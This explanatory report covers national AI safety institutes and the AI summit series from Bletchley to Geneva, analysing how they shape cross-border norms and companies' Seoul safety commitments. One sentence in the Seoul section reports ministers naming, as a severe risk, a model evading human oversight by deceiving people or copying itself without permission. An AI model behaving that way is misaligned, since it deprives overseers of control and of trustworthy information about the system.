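# How national AI safety institutes and international AI summits shape cross-border norms

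## What are AI safety institutes and AI summits, and what is a norm?

An AI safety institute is a body within government, or with a government mandate, that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings where leaders and ministers discuss AI with researchers, civil society groups and the companies that build it. In November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park and launched the first institute. Neither institutes nor summits can bind another country. A summit declaration creates no legal duty, and most institutes cannot compel companies even in their own countries. Any influence they have across borders must therefore come by other means, chiefly through norms, which are shared expectations about how states or companies ought to behave, whether or not a law requires it.

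### Why governments set up the institutes

The British institute began as a task force. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to gather expertise on the most advanced models, and in September it renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October the prime minister announced a permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, according to Donelan's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee.

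The government set out its reasons in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In the foreword, Donelan called the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment". The speed of progress had come as a surprise, and the new institute's mission was to minimise such surprises. The government was also concerned that only a few private organisations were testing the most advanced models, mostly inside the companies that had built them, with no common standard of quality and no way for outsiders to verify the results. It argued that only a state could run some tests, because questions of national security require very sensitive knowledge. The institute would not be a regulator, certify any model as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one.

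The United States announced an institute in the same month, and Japan established one in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three together. Each is a technical body inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI but no regulatory powers. They mainly do testing, supported by research, standards work and cooperation with industry and other governments. By October 2024, the EU, Singapore, France and Canada also had an institute or something close to one, bringing the total to seven jurisdictions.

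The institutes differ in funding, structure and powers. Britain had committed around £100 million, the United States $10 million and about a dozen staff. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre. The EU's AI Office differs most from the others because it also enforces binding law, the EU AI Act, as the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out. According to Araujo and colleagues, critics were already complaining that the institutes were too specialised, risked duplicating the work of standards organisations and were too close to the industry they were meant to test.

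In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) links the change to a narrower focus on national security. The institute still lists testing leading systems before public release among its tasks, and "AI safety institute" remains the usual generic term for such bodies.

### The summit series

Four AI summits have taken place. The fifth is scheduled for 2027 in Geneva, according to the Swiss government's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates is due to host the next in 2028, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

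| Date | Host | Official title |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | South Korea (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit |
| February 2025 | France (Paris) | AI Action Summit |
| February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | Geneva AI Summit |

Other institutions were already working on international AI norms when the summits began. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles, a non-binding text on trustworthy AI. In 2023 Japan used its presidency of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, to start the Hiroshima Process, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

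Political scientists call such an arrangement, with several overlapping institutions and none in charge, a regime complex. It lets governments choose their forum. A state that dislikes where one meeting is heading can put its effort into another, and a host can declare that a subject belongs elsewhere. It also means that no body has the authority to decide between two texts that conflict.

### The vocabulary

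Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the Bletchley meeting, described them as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model therefore stops being frontier AI when newer models surpass it, as has happened to OpenAI's GPT-4 since the Bletchley meeting.

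An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. For example, the UK institute has given models cyber-security tasks at the level of a professional with more than ten years' experience, and frontier models have completed such tasks.

Evaluations are hard to compare unless testers work in the same way, so testers need standards. A standard is a common specification or procedure, precise enough for others to follow or check work against. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is one example. A standard sets out how a company can do something properly, while a norm establishes whether the company ought to do it at all.

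Soft law consists of written commitments, such as declarations and principles, that are not legally binding. In the Bletchley Declaration, for example, the signatory governments affirmed that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", but no court enforces that commitment and there is no penalty for breaking it.

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems people discuss, in what terms, and which options they consider. For the first summit, the UK government picked two categories of risk: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber-attack, and the loss of human control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international forums and to each country's domestic policy, without denying that they were problems.

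The standard academic definition of a norm, from Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), is "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". One example is the rule that armies do not attack medical personnel. A norm differs from a habit because people believe they ought to follow it. Breaking it draws disapproval, and violators feel obliged to explain themselves. For example, the United States kept land mines in South Korea while much of the world was turning against them, and took care to explain why. Finnemore and Sikkink read those explanations as proof that the United States recognised the emerging norm, since otherwise it would have had nothing to justify.

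### How norms spread

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, advocates, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. He promoted its cause through the first Geneva Convention. Such advocates need an organisation to work from, and its make-up shapes what they can promote. AI summits and institutes can serve this purpose.

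If enough states adopt the norm, the process reaches a tipping point, which rarely happens before about a third of all states have done so. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach that point. Only twenty states introduced it between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, but some forty-eight followed in the next twenty years. The campaign against land mines moved much faster, growing from about 60 supporting states in May 1997 to 124 that backed the Ottawa treaty that December.

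The second stage, the norm cascade, begins after the tipping point. Governments now adopt the norm even without domestic pressure, because they want to look legitimate, belong, or think well of themselves. In the third stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Few governments today, for example, debate whether women should vote.

The spread of a norm depends on which states adopt it as well as how many. Some states are critical, meaning the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain made land mines, so their support in 1997 carried more weight than that of a country without any. The United States stayed outside the treaty, but the cascade happened anyway. By this criterion, the critical states for frontier AI would be the United States and China, where the leading developers are. However, power does not guarantee that other states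 will follow. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first to give women the vote, ten to twenty years before Britain and the United States. Normative leadership, in this sense, requires that others follow a state in deciding what counts as proper conduct, not just that the state claims to lead.

The account has gaps, some of which Finnemore and Sikkink concede. They have no theory of why tipping occurs and cannot predict when it will. Many norms never reach that point. The temperance movement, for example, failed even though it shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink also wrote about states, whereas much of the conduct at issue in AI is by companies. They mention corporate behaviour only in passing, when they describe activists who lobbied McDonald's directly over its packaging. One hypothesis they collect from other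 scholars does apply easily to AI, which is that clear and specific norms do better than vague ones. It is easier to see when a company breaks the norm "Let an outside body test the model before release" than when it breaks "Develop AI responsibly".

Experts can also quietly bring a norm into government. The political scientist Peter Haas uses the term epistemic community for a network of specialists who share both an understanding of a problem and a view of what policy should do about it. In the Mediterranean clean-up, which Haas studied, ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists, which is partly why their norms prevailed over others. AI safety institutes bring specialists into government in a similar way. The British one recruited dozens of researchers, some of them leading specialists in AI safety. But experts can also keep norms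 out. At the World Bank, economists resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits. Technical specialists may similarly favour the AI risks they know how to measure.

### Four questions for judging the evidence

Governments like to announce that a norm exists. Four questions help to check:

1. Is the matter on the agenda?
2. Is it in an agreed text?
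3. Do actors behave accordingly?
4. Is there a cost for not doing so?

The answers to these questions can differ. A text may have many signatures but no effect on conduct. Actors may also do what a norm would require for unrelated reasons, which makes the fourth question especially important. Costs here include sanctions and lost business, as well as public criticism and having to offer excuses. The first question can mislead late in a norm's life cycle, because a fully internalised norm drops off the agenda once nobody disputes it.

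The moratorium on nuclear test explosions is a good trial case because states have largely observed it, although the treaty behind it has never entered into force. The issue is certainly on the international agenda. The United Nations holds its *International Day against Nuclear Tests* every 29 August, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that US and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed testing.

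The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is also an agreed text, and its history shows that the choice of forum can affect the outcome. The Conference on Disarmament negotiated the treaty but could not reach the consensus its rules require, so the treaty went to the UN General Assembly, according to *30 years later* (2026) by the physicians' organisation IPPNW. The Assembly voted 158 to 3 in favour, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The treaty takes effect only if 44 named states all ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States and China, which never ratified, and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

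States have largely followed the norm in practice. They set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the treaty, but in this century only North Korea has openly tested, most recently in September 2017. The United States alleges that China carried out a very small explosion in June 2020, though Kimball, in a second speech under the same title for the Arms Control Association, called the monitoring data inconclusive. The global sensor network can miss very low yields, and on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. Kimball also considers further tests by the major nuclear powers technically and militarily unnecessary. If so, these states may be holding back as much for convenience as from any sense of obligation.

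Evidence that violators face consequences helps to separate the two. The UN Security Council answered North Korea's tests with sanctions. The consequences for a great power are less certain. In October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote that he had ordered US tests "because of other countries testing programs", and the energy secretary quickly denied any such plan. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that no test had followed by late September 2026. Like the land mines in Korea, Trump's proposed breach came with an excuse. Kimball expects that a US test would meet strong opposition at home and set off a chain of tests abroad, but this is a campaigner's forecast, and nobody has faced those consequences yet. The moratorium qualifies as a norm, though a contested one.

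People disagree about how far nuclear examples can guide thinking about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from one field for the other. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware while AI has uses across the whole economy, that AI development is hard to detect, that private companies do much of it, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if the fields are not closely similar, because finding out why a nuclear arrangement would fail for AI is also a lesson. The difference between the fields matters most for the third of the four questions, because seismic stations can detect most nuclear explosions without the tester's consent, but an outside body can usually examine an unreleased AI model only if the developer allows it.

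## How do summit hosts decide what governments discuss and sign?

A host government cannot make its guests sign anything, but it prepares the meeting, and most of what leaders sign is worked out before they arrive. Diplomats and experts usually spend weeks on the final document of an international conference, according to Worldcrunch. By the time the leaders arrive, only a few passages remain in brackets, which mark wording the negotiators could not agree on. A host that wants to influence the outcome therefore has to act early. It chooses the title and themes, draws up the guest list, commissions papers, writes the first draft of the declaration and often has a say in who hosts next.

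### The host's tools

Hosts first choose the summit's title and themes. Switzerland announced those for its June 2027 summit ten months ahead. The title and themes determine which subjects governments can raise without having to justify them. A minister would have to explain why the price of computing power belongs at an AI Safety Summit, or why the loss of human control belongs at an AI Impact Summit. Themes also tend to become the headings of the final text. India chose seven themes for the New Delhi summit, and the body of the declaration has one section for each.

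The guest list determines whose agreement the host needs. A small meeting can produce a more specific text because fewer governments have to accept each sentence, but few governments will sign it. A host can also split the meeting into sessions with different guests and give each session its own document.

Before the meeting, the host commissions papers, such as a scientific review or a set of guiding principles. Many governments lack the staff to analyse every item on the agenda, so the host's paper easily becomes the basis for discussion. It also provides material for the declaration, because a government that would never accept a new duty may still agree to welcome a report.

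The host's officials usually write the first draft, and other governments respond to it. The host can drop a topic by not writing about it, while a guest that wants it back must propose wording and persuade the others. The short time before a summit also helps the host. The Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. EU governments began a written vote on its statement on 5 February and finished the next evening, all in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Any guest that wanted a substantial change after that would have had to reopen a text that 27 governments had already approved.

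The next host takes over all these tools and may use them for different ends. Governments volunteer for the role, as Switzerland did a year and a half after Bletchley (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). Co-chairing provides some continuity. The United Kingdom co-chaired the Seoul summit after hosting the one at Bletchley, and India co-chaired the Paris summit a year before hosting in New Delhi.

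Invited governments have one strong way to counter the host's influence. They can refuse to sign, or threaten to. The more the host wants a particular government's signature, the more leverage that government gains by threatening to withhold it.

### Bletchley Park

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) reflects the United Kingdom's decision to confine the summit to misuse and loss of control. It covers fairness, bias, privacy and human rights in a single paragraph, where governments call these issues "critically important" and welcome other forums' work on them. Much of the rest is about frontier AI. Governments warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and are especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the spread of disinformation. They are concerned partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do,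 which makes the risks hard to predict.

Their promises were much more cautious than their warnings. Governments "resolve" four times in the text, each time to cooperate, keep talking or support research. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies at home, including tools for safety testing. The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" appear five times. The governments said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they planned to meet it. The only item with a date was another meeting in 2024.

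Each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. Such escape clauses made it easier for governments with very different systems to sign the same declaration. The British had invited China, and both China and the United States are among the 28 countries that, together with the EU, agreed to it. All of them were represented at the meeting, so the number reflects how many governments were invited more than the level of support in the rest of the world. Only New Zealand has joined since, in October 2024.

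The British government also used the months before the summit to prepare material for discussion. In a statement to Parliament, it described gathering views from hundreds of domestic stakeholders and encouraging leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. It also announced a "State of the Science" report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, later called the International AI Safety Report. The next host therefore had a paper on frontier risk before it had chosen its own themes.

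### Seoul

South Korea and the United Kingdom, which co-hosted the second summit in May 2024, divided it into a leaders' session on the first day and a ministers' session on the second. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the organisers planned to ask a limited number of participants at the leaders' session how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments. This planned follow-up was modest, but it was new to the series.

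The AI Seoul Summit produced three intergovernmental texts, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Companies made separate pledges, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

Ten countries and the EU agreed to the leaders' Seoul Declaration, in which the agenda had already begun to widen. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and referred to a "broad range of risks" without naming any particular danger. They also supported work in other forums, including the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the United Nations.

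The same leaders agreed to an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which concerns methods more than policy. Governments with safety institutes or similar bodies would try to make their technical methods compatible. They might share information about models, monitor incidents, and exchange or jointly create evaluations. The leaders also declared an ambition to form an international network, which became the Network.

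The ministers' statement is the most specific text in the series. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed that some AI capabilities could pose severe risks, and they described two. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without precautions. They also recognised their growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their countries.

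The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented the ministers' agreement on thresholds for those risks as a commitment by 27 nations. The agreed wording is softer: ministers "plan to collaborate" on thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France. Still, the text set a topic and a deadline, so anyone could later check whether the proposals had appeared.

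MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' session but stayed out of the agreement. Brazil and Ireland, which had both been at Bletchley, are also missing from the list of signatories, although the EU's agreement partly covered Ireland. Mexico and New Zealand were new. China is also absent from the leaders' declaration, which was vague, so the more precise wording of the ministers' agreement may not be why China stayed out.

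### Paris

France hosted the next full summit and renamed it the AI Action Summit. The focus expanded to innovation and economic opportunity, and President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion in private investment for AI in France. The Cambridge AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who took part, wrote about it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He reported that organisations wanting to present work on security threats or company safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city, and that the organisers put discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room. Ó hÉigeartaigh had come hoping to continue the Bletchley agenda and was disappointed, but the change of subject is also clear from the summit's statement.

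The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version circulated to EU governments three days before the summit, lists six priorities, including access to AI, the future of work, sustainability and avoiding market concentration. It names safety among the desired qualities of AI, alongside openness and ethics, but only one short paragraph discusses safety at any length. In that paragraph, participants praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made at them, and promise to keep addressing the risks of AI "to information integrity". A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, following the approach of earlier summits.

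The thresholds for severe risk are missing altogether. Ministers in Seoul wanted proposals ready for France to consider, but France was not obliged to take them up. Much of what one host puts into a declaration survives only if the next host chooses to keep it.

The French text did contain some initiatives, however. The founding members launched a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest. Participants also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and the summit was the first in the series to discuss energy. They reaffirmed a commitment to set up a global dialogue and an independent scientific panel under the UN. *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit*, from the Washington think tank New America, stresses the effort to include countries outside the rich world in setting a global agenda. Bletchley was weak on this, and France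 deserves some credit for tackling it.

Britain and the United States, two of the most important guests, then refused to sign the Paris declaration. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes a brief statement from a British government spokesperson, who said that Britain agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and thought it did not deal well enough with harder questions about national security. Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same explanation in a letter to a fellow member of the House of Lords, and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cyber-security.

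Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact feared that the decision would undermine Britain's credibility on safe AI. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it left British companies free to work closely with American partners.

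The Americans declined to set out their reasons, according to the Law Gazette, so their views have to be pieced together from a speech and press reports. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and that growth should come before safety. CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports in *France's AI Action Summit* that the Americans objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to references to inclusivity and diversity. Britain refused to sign because it thought the text did too little about governance, while the United States seems to have thought it did too much.

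The American objections were known before the signing. According to the RUSI commentary, *The Times* reported on the first day that the United States had asked for a statement that did not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the UN. If so, the French met only one of the three conditions. The text of 7 February omits existential risk but mentions the UN and the environment, along with gender equality and human rights. The host chose to keep its own themes rather than secure an American signature.

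About 60 countries signed. The Law Gazette counted 60 national governments, plus the EU and the African Union, while CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs in total. China signed this time, as did India.

### New Delhi

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or pillars. The official summit titles had moved from safety to action to impact. India was also the first developing country to host, and the order of the declaration reflects its priorities. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists access to AI resources first, economic growth and social good second, and "Secure and Trusted AI" third, followed by science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency.

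Papers and projects prepared for a summit can also fill its declaration, as they did in New Delhi. Under the heading of access, governments "take note" of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which in diplomatic language means they acknowledge it without necessarily approving of it. They also take note of a collection of successful AI applications, a network of scientific institutions, principles for retraining workers and two "playbooks", among other things, using the phrase six times in all. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, and the words "risk", "safety" and "governance" do not appear.

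One sentence about security closely resembles a sentence from Bletchley. In 2023, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence uses the milder term "security aspects" instead of "risks" and no longer calls the work urgent, even though the models had become far more capable.

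The text of the declaration was nearly complete by 10 February 2026, nine days before the leaders met. The revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) differs from the final version only in small language corrections and in the blanks left for the endorsing countries. Indian officials then sought endorsements. On 20 February, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 70 countries had signed and that he hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The declaration came out late the next day.

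The search for signatures also explains why reports give different totals. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) gave the initial count as 86 countries and two international organisations, so some newspapers printed 86 and others 88. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported on 24 February. A list published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade dates from partway through this process and has 89 entries, covering 87 countries (including Bangladesh), the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. With Costa Rica and Guatemala, the total is 89 countries and two organisations, or 91.

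The range of countries is even more notable than the number. This was the first summit declaration since Bletchley that both the United States and China endorsed. Russia and Ukraine also endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing from the list of endorsers.

Britain endorsed the declaration too, which makes its explanation for Paris harder to accept. It had wanted more clarity on global governance and more about national security, but this text mentions neither. Britain may have lowered its expectations of the summits, or the American position may have mattered more in Paris than Downing Street admitted. America's conduct is easier to explain, because the text no longer mentioned the UN, diversity, human rights or governance. The head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, could therefore say at the same summit that "we totally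 reject global governance of AI" without contradicting the declaration.

Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports complaints that the summit text was too generic to protect the public. In Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says people discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever". None of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful about a separate set of voluntary company pledges to publish data about how people use AI and to test models in more languages. He thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all.

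### Did wider support cost substance?

Critics of the series often say that hosts obtained more signatures by asking for less. The table compares the texts, and its Paris entries follow the version of 7 February 2025.

| Text | Signatories | Risks named | Typical verbs | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Misuse, loss of control, cyber-security, biotechnology, disinformation | resolve, affirm, encourage | Support a research network; meet again in 2024 |
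| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None in particular | recognize, support, strive | Work towards a network on safety science; meet in France |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | recognize, plan, affirm | Seek proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the French summit |
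| Paris Statement, 2025 | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | Threats to information integrity; also digital divides and market concentration | recognize, underline, reaffirm | Start a UN dialogue and scientific panel; continue work on transparency |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 89 countries and two organisations | None called a risk; energy demand and "security aspects" | take note, recognize | Continued cooperation, with no date or task |

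Word counts seem to support the criticism. The word "risk", including compounds such as "risk-based", occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, 22 times in the longer Seoul ministers' statement, once in the Paris text and never in New Delhi's. Over the same period, the number of signatory countries tripled.

But the pattern does not prove that hosts had to weaken the wording to gain signatories. The Seoul leaders' declaration was vague about risk, yet it had the fewest signatories in the table. One day later, almost three times as many countries signed the ministers' far more specific text. In Paris, the British gave vague wording as one of their reasons for not signing.

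Much of the growth in signatories also came from invitations. Bletchley included 28 countries, and nobody knows how many others would have signed its declaration if they had been there. There is some evidence that a wide range of governments can agree on a text about safety. In 2024, the UN General Assembly accepted the need for safeguards when it adopted by consensus a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which leaders at the Seoul summit soon welcomed. The resolution was no more binding than a summit declaration.

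The evidence for a trade is strongest for the United States. It signed texts on catastrophic risk under one president. Under the next, it refused a text that mentioned the UN and diversity, then endorsed one that left those subjects out. No published record shows that India removed them at American request, so the trade remains an inference, but any host would have learned what to avoid from France's experience a year earlier. For most other endorsers, there is no comparable sign of demands for a weaker text, and some, including the EU countries, had signed stronger ones.

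One reply is that inclusion is not a concession, because a norm cannot spread among countries that have no part in it. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point for a norm at about a third of all states, which would be about 64 of the UN's 193 members. Bletchley was far below that number, Paris was just short of it, and New Delhi, with 89, was well above it. Governments that depend on other countries' models also have their own reasons to care about those models, and may reasonably ask why they should follow rules written by the countries that sell the technology.

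This is a good argument for inviting more countries, but it does not justify the New Delhi text. The threshold applies to states that adopt a norm, and it is hard to identify any conduct that the New Delhi signatories accepted as an obligation, on either safety or development. Countries that came for better access to computing power received a charter that governments "take note of" as "voluntary and non-binding". Nolan observes that the declaration also avoided the main obstacle to access, which is that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. One could say India had changed the summit's priorities if it had exchanged firm safety commitments for firm commitments on access, but both sets of commitments were weak.

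A better argument for New Delhi is that it brought the United States, China and much of the developing world back together, and a later host could try to agree on something more demanding with them. Ó hÉigeartaigh had advised against such a broad agenda in the RUSI commentary. He argued that combining extreme risks with inclusion, economic growth and present-day harms would at best produce watered-down results, and that safety and security needed a separate process with closer ties to technical experts. He also thought that the United States would accept a narrow agenda more easily. The New Delhi text was diluted, as he had feared, but it also showed that a broad text could win American support if it required little enough.

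### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

Switzerland has to choose between these approaches or combine them. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Ambassador Schneider (2026) said on 20 February that the Swiss had "not yet decided about the focus" and would develop it with all countries. He promised to build on existing forums and previous summits instead of duplicating them.

Schneider did not want one institution to govern all of AI, and he compared it with the engine. In the past two hundred years, nobody has created a single authority for engines. Countries have written thousands of technical, legal and social rules for machines with engines, and have aligned the rules for aircraft more closely than those for cars, which people mostly use locally. On this view, a summit would be a place to find gaps in the rules and connect different sets of them. Schneider also recommended the Council of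 Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whose negotiations he had led. A host can thus use its position to promote an agreement made elsewhere.

Consultation soon followed. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) combines the findings of an invitation-only roundtable in Zurich on 1 April with 55 written submissions, 52 of them substantive. Two Swiss officials, including Schneider, helped moderate the roundtable. Its results went to a meeting in Bern later that month, four months before the government settled its strategy.

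The Swiss Federal Council published that strategy on 12 August in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The two-day summit, titled "Bridging Innovation and Trust", will take place at the Palexpo conference centre. One priority, AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, continues the theme of New Delhi. The other, the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", brings the word "safe" back into the programme, but applies it to the use of AI, whereas Bletchley was mainly concerned with what developers build. The sessions and the draft declaration will determine whether this priority includes testing frontier models. The Swiss government describes the framework as deliberately open to accommodate new developments, and plans a series of preparatory events called Road to Geneva.

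The Swiss Federal Council also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit. She will help shape the summit's scientific and international positioning and can propose initiatives. The main event will cost an estimated 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but the council says their money will not influence the agenda or the political outcome. That rule is sensible because the AI industry has so much to spend, but companies that aren't sponsors will also have views on the agenda.

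Andrey (2026), a member of the Swiss National Council, argued in the column *Parldigi direkt* on 25 November that the summit must bring results and not just a nice group photo. The government's published aims are more general. It hopes for partnerships, initiatives and "joint approaches" that last beyond the summit.

The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit and co-chair the 2027 summit in Geneva, according to an Emirati state news agency report carried in Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). The agency presented the choice of host as recognition of the country's role in technology and AI governance. The Emirates had taken part in the summits since Bletchley and had endorsed the New Delhi text. Swiss President Guy Parmelin confirmed the 2028 host in New Delhi when he announced that Geneva would hold the 2027 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva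 to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

The 2028 host was known six months before Geneva had a theme, so the Swiss cannot offer the succession to another country in return for support. But they can negotiate with their successor while the Geneva text is still a draft. Ministers in Seoul left their thresholds for severe risk to the French government, which did not take them up. If Switzerland wants a commitment to last beyond June 2027, it can ask its Emirati co-chair to put the item on the 2028 agenda before the Geneva text is signed.

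## Have AI companies kept the promises they made at the summits?

Some companies have partly kept their promises. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were more demanding than anything governments signed there or have signed since. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published the safety frameworks they promised, though several frameworks left out things the companies had agreed to include. It is much harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

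### What companies promised in Seoul

The main promise had a deadline. Each company would publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. It has eight numbered clauses, under which companies promised to:

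1. Assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training, taking outside evaluations into account.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how they chose them, and monitor how close their models are.
3. Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including protection for the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).
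4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all.
5. Keep investing in their ability to do all of this.
6. Give people inside the company the responsibility and resources for it.
7. Report publicly on progress, except where that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information, and share more in confidence with trusted bodies such as their home governments.
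8. Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess the risks and check that the company follows its framework.

Clause 4 is the strictest because it is the only one that rules out an action. Clause 8 is the easiest to satisfy, since a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. Companies also affirmed existing good practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound, but these had no deadline.

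Companies choose their own thresholds, but they should do so with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and in line with any relevant international agreements. France did not take up the Seoul ministers' plan for common thresholds, so companies had none to align with.

The commitments name nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking them. They also let companies change their approach to any of the eight clauses if they announce the change and explain why, a provision that became important in 2026.

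### Who signed, and who published

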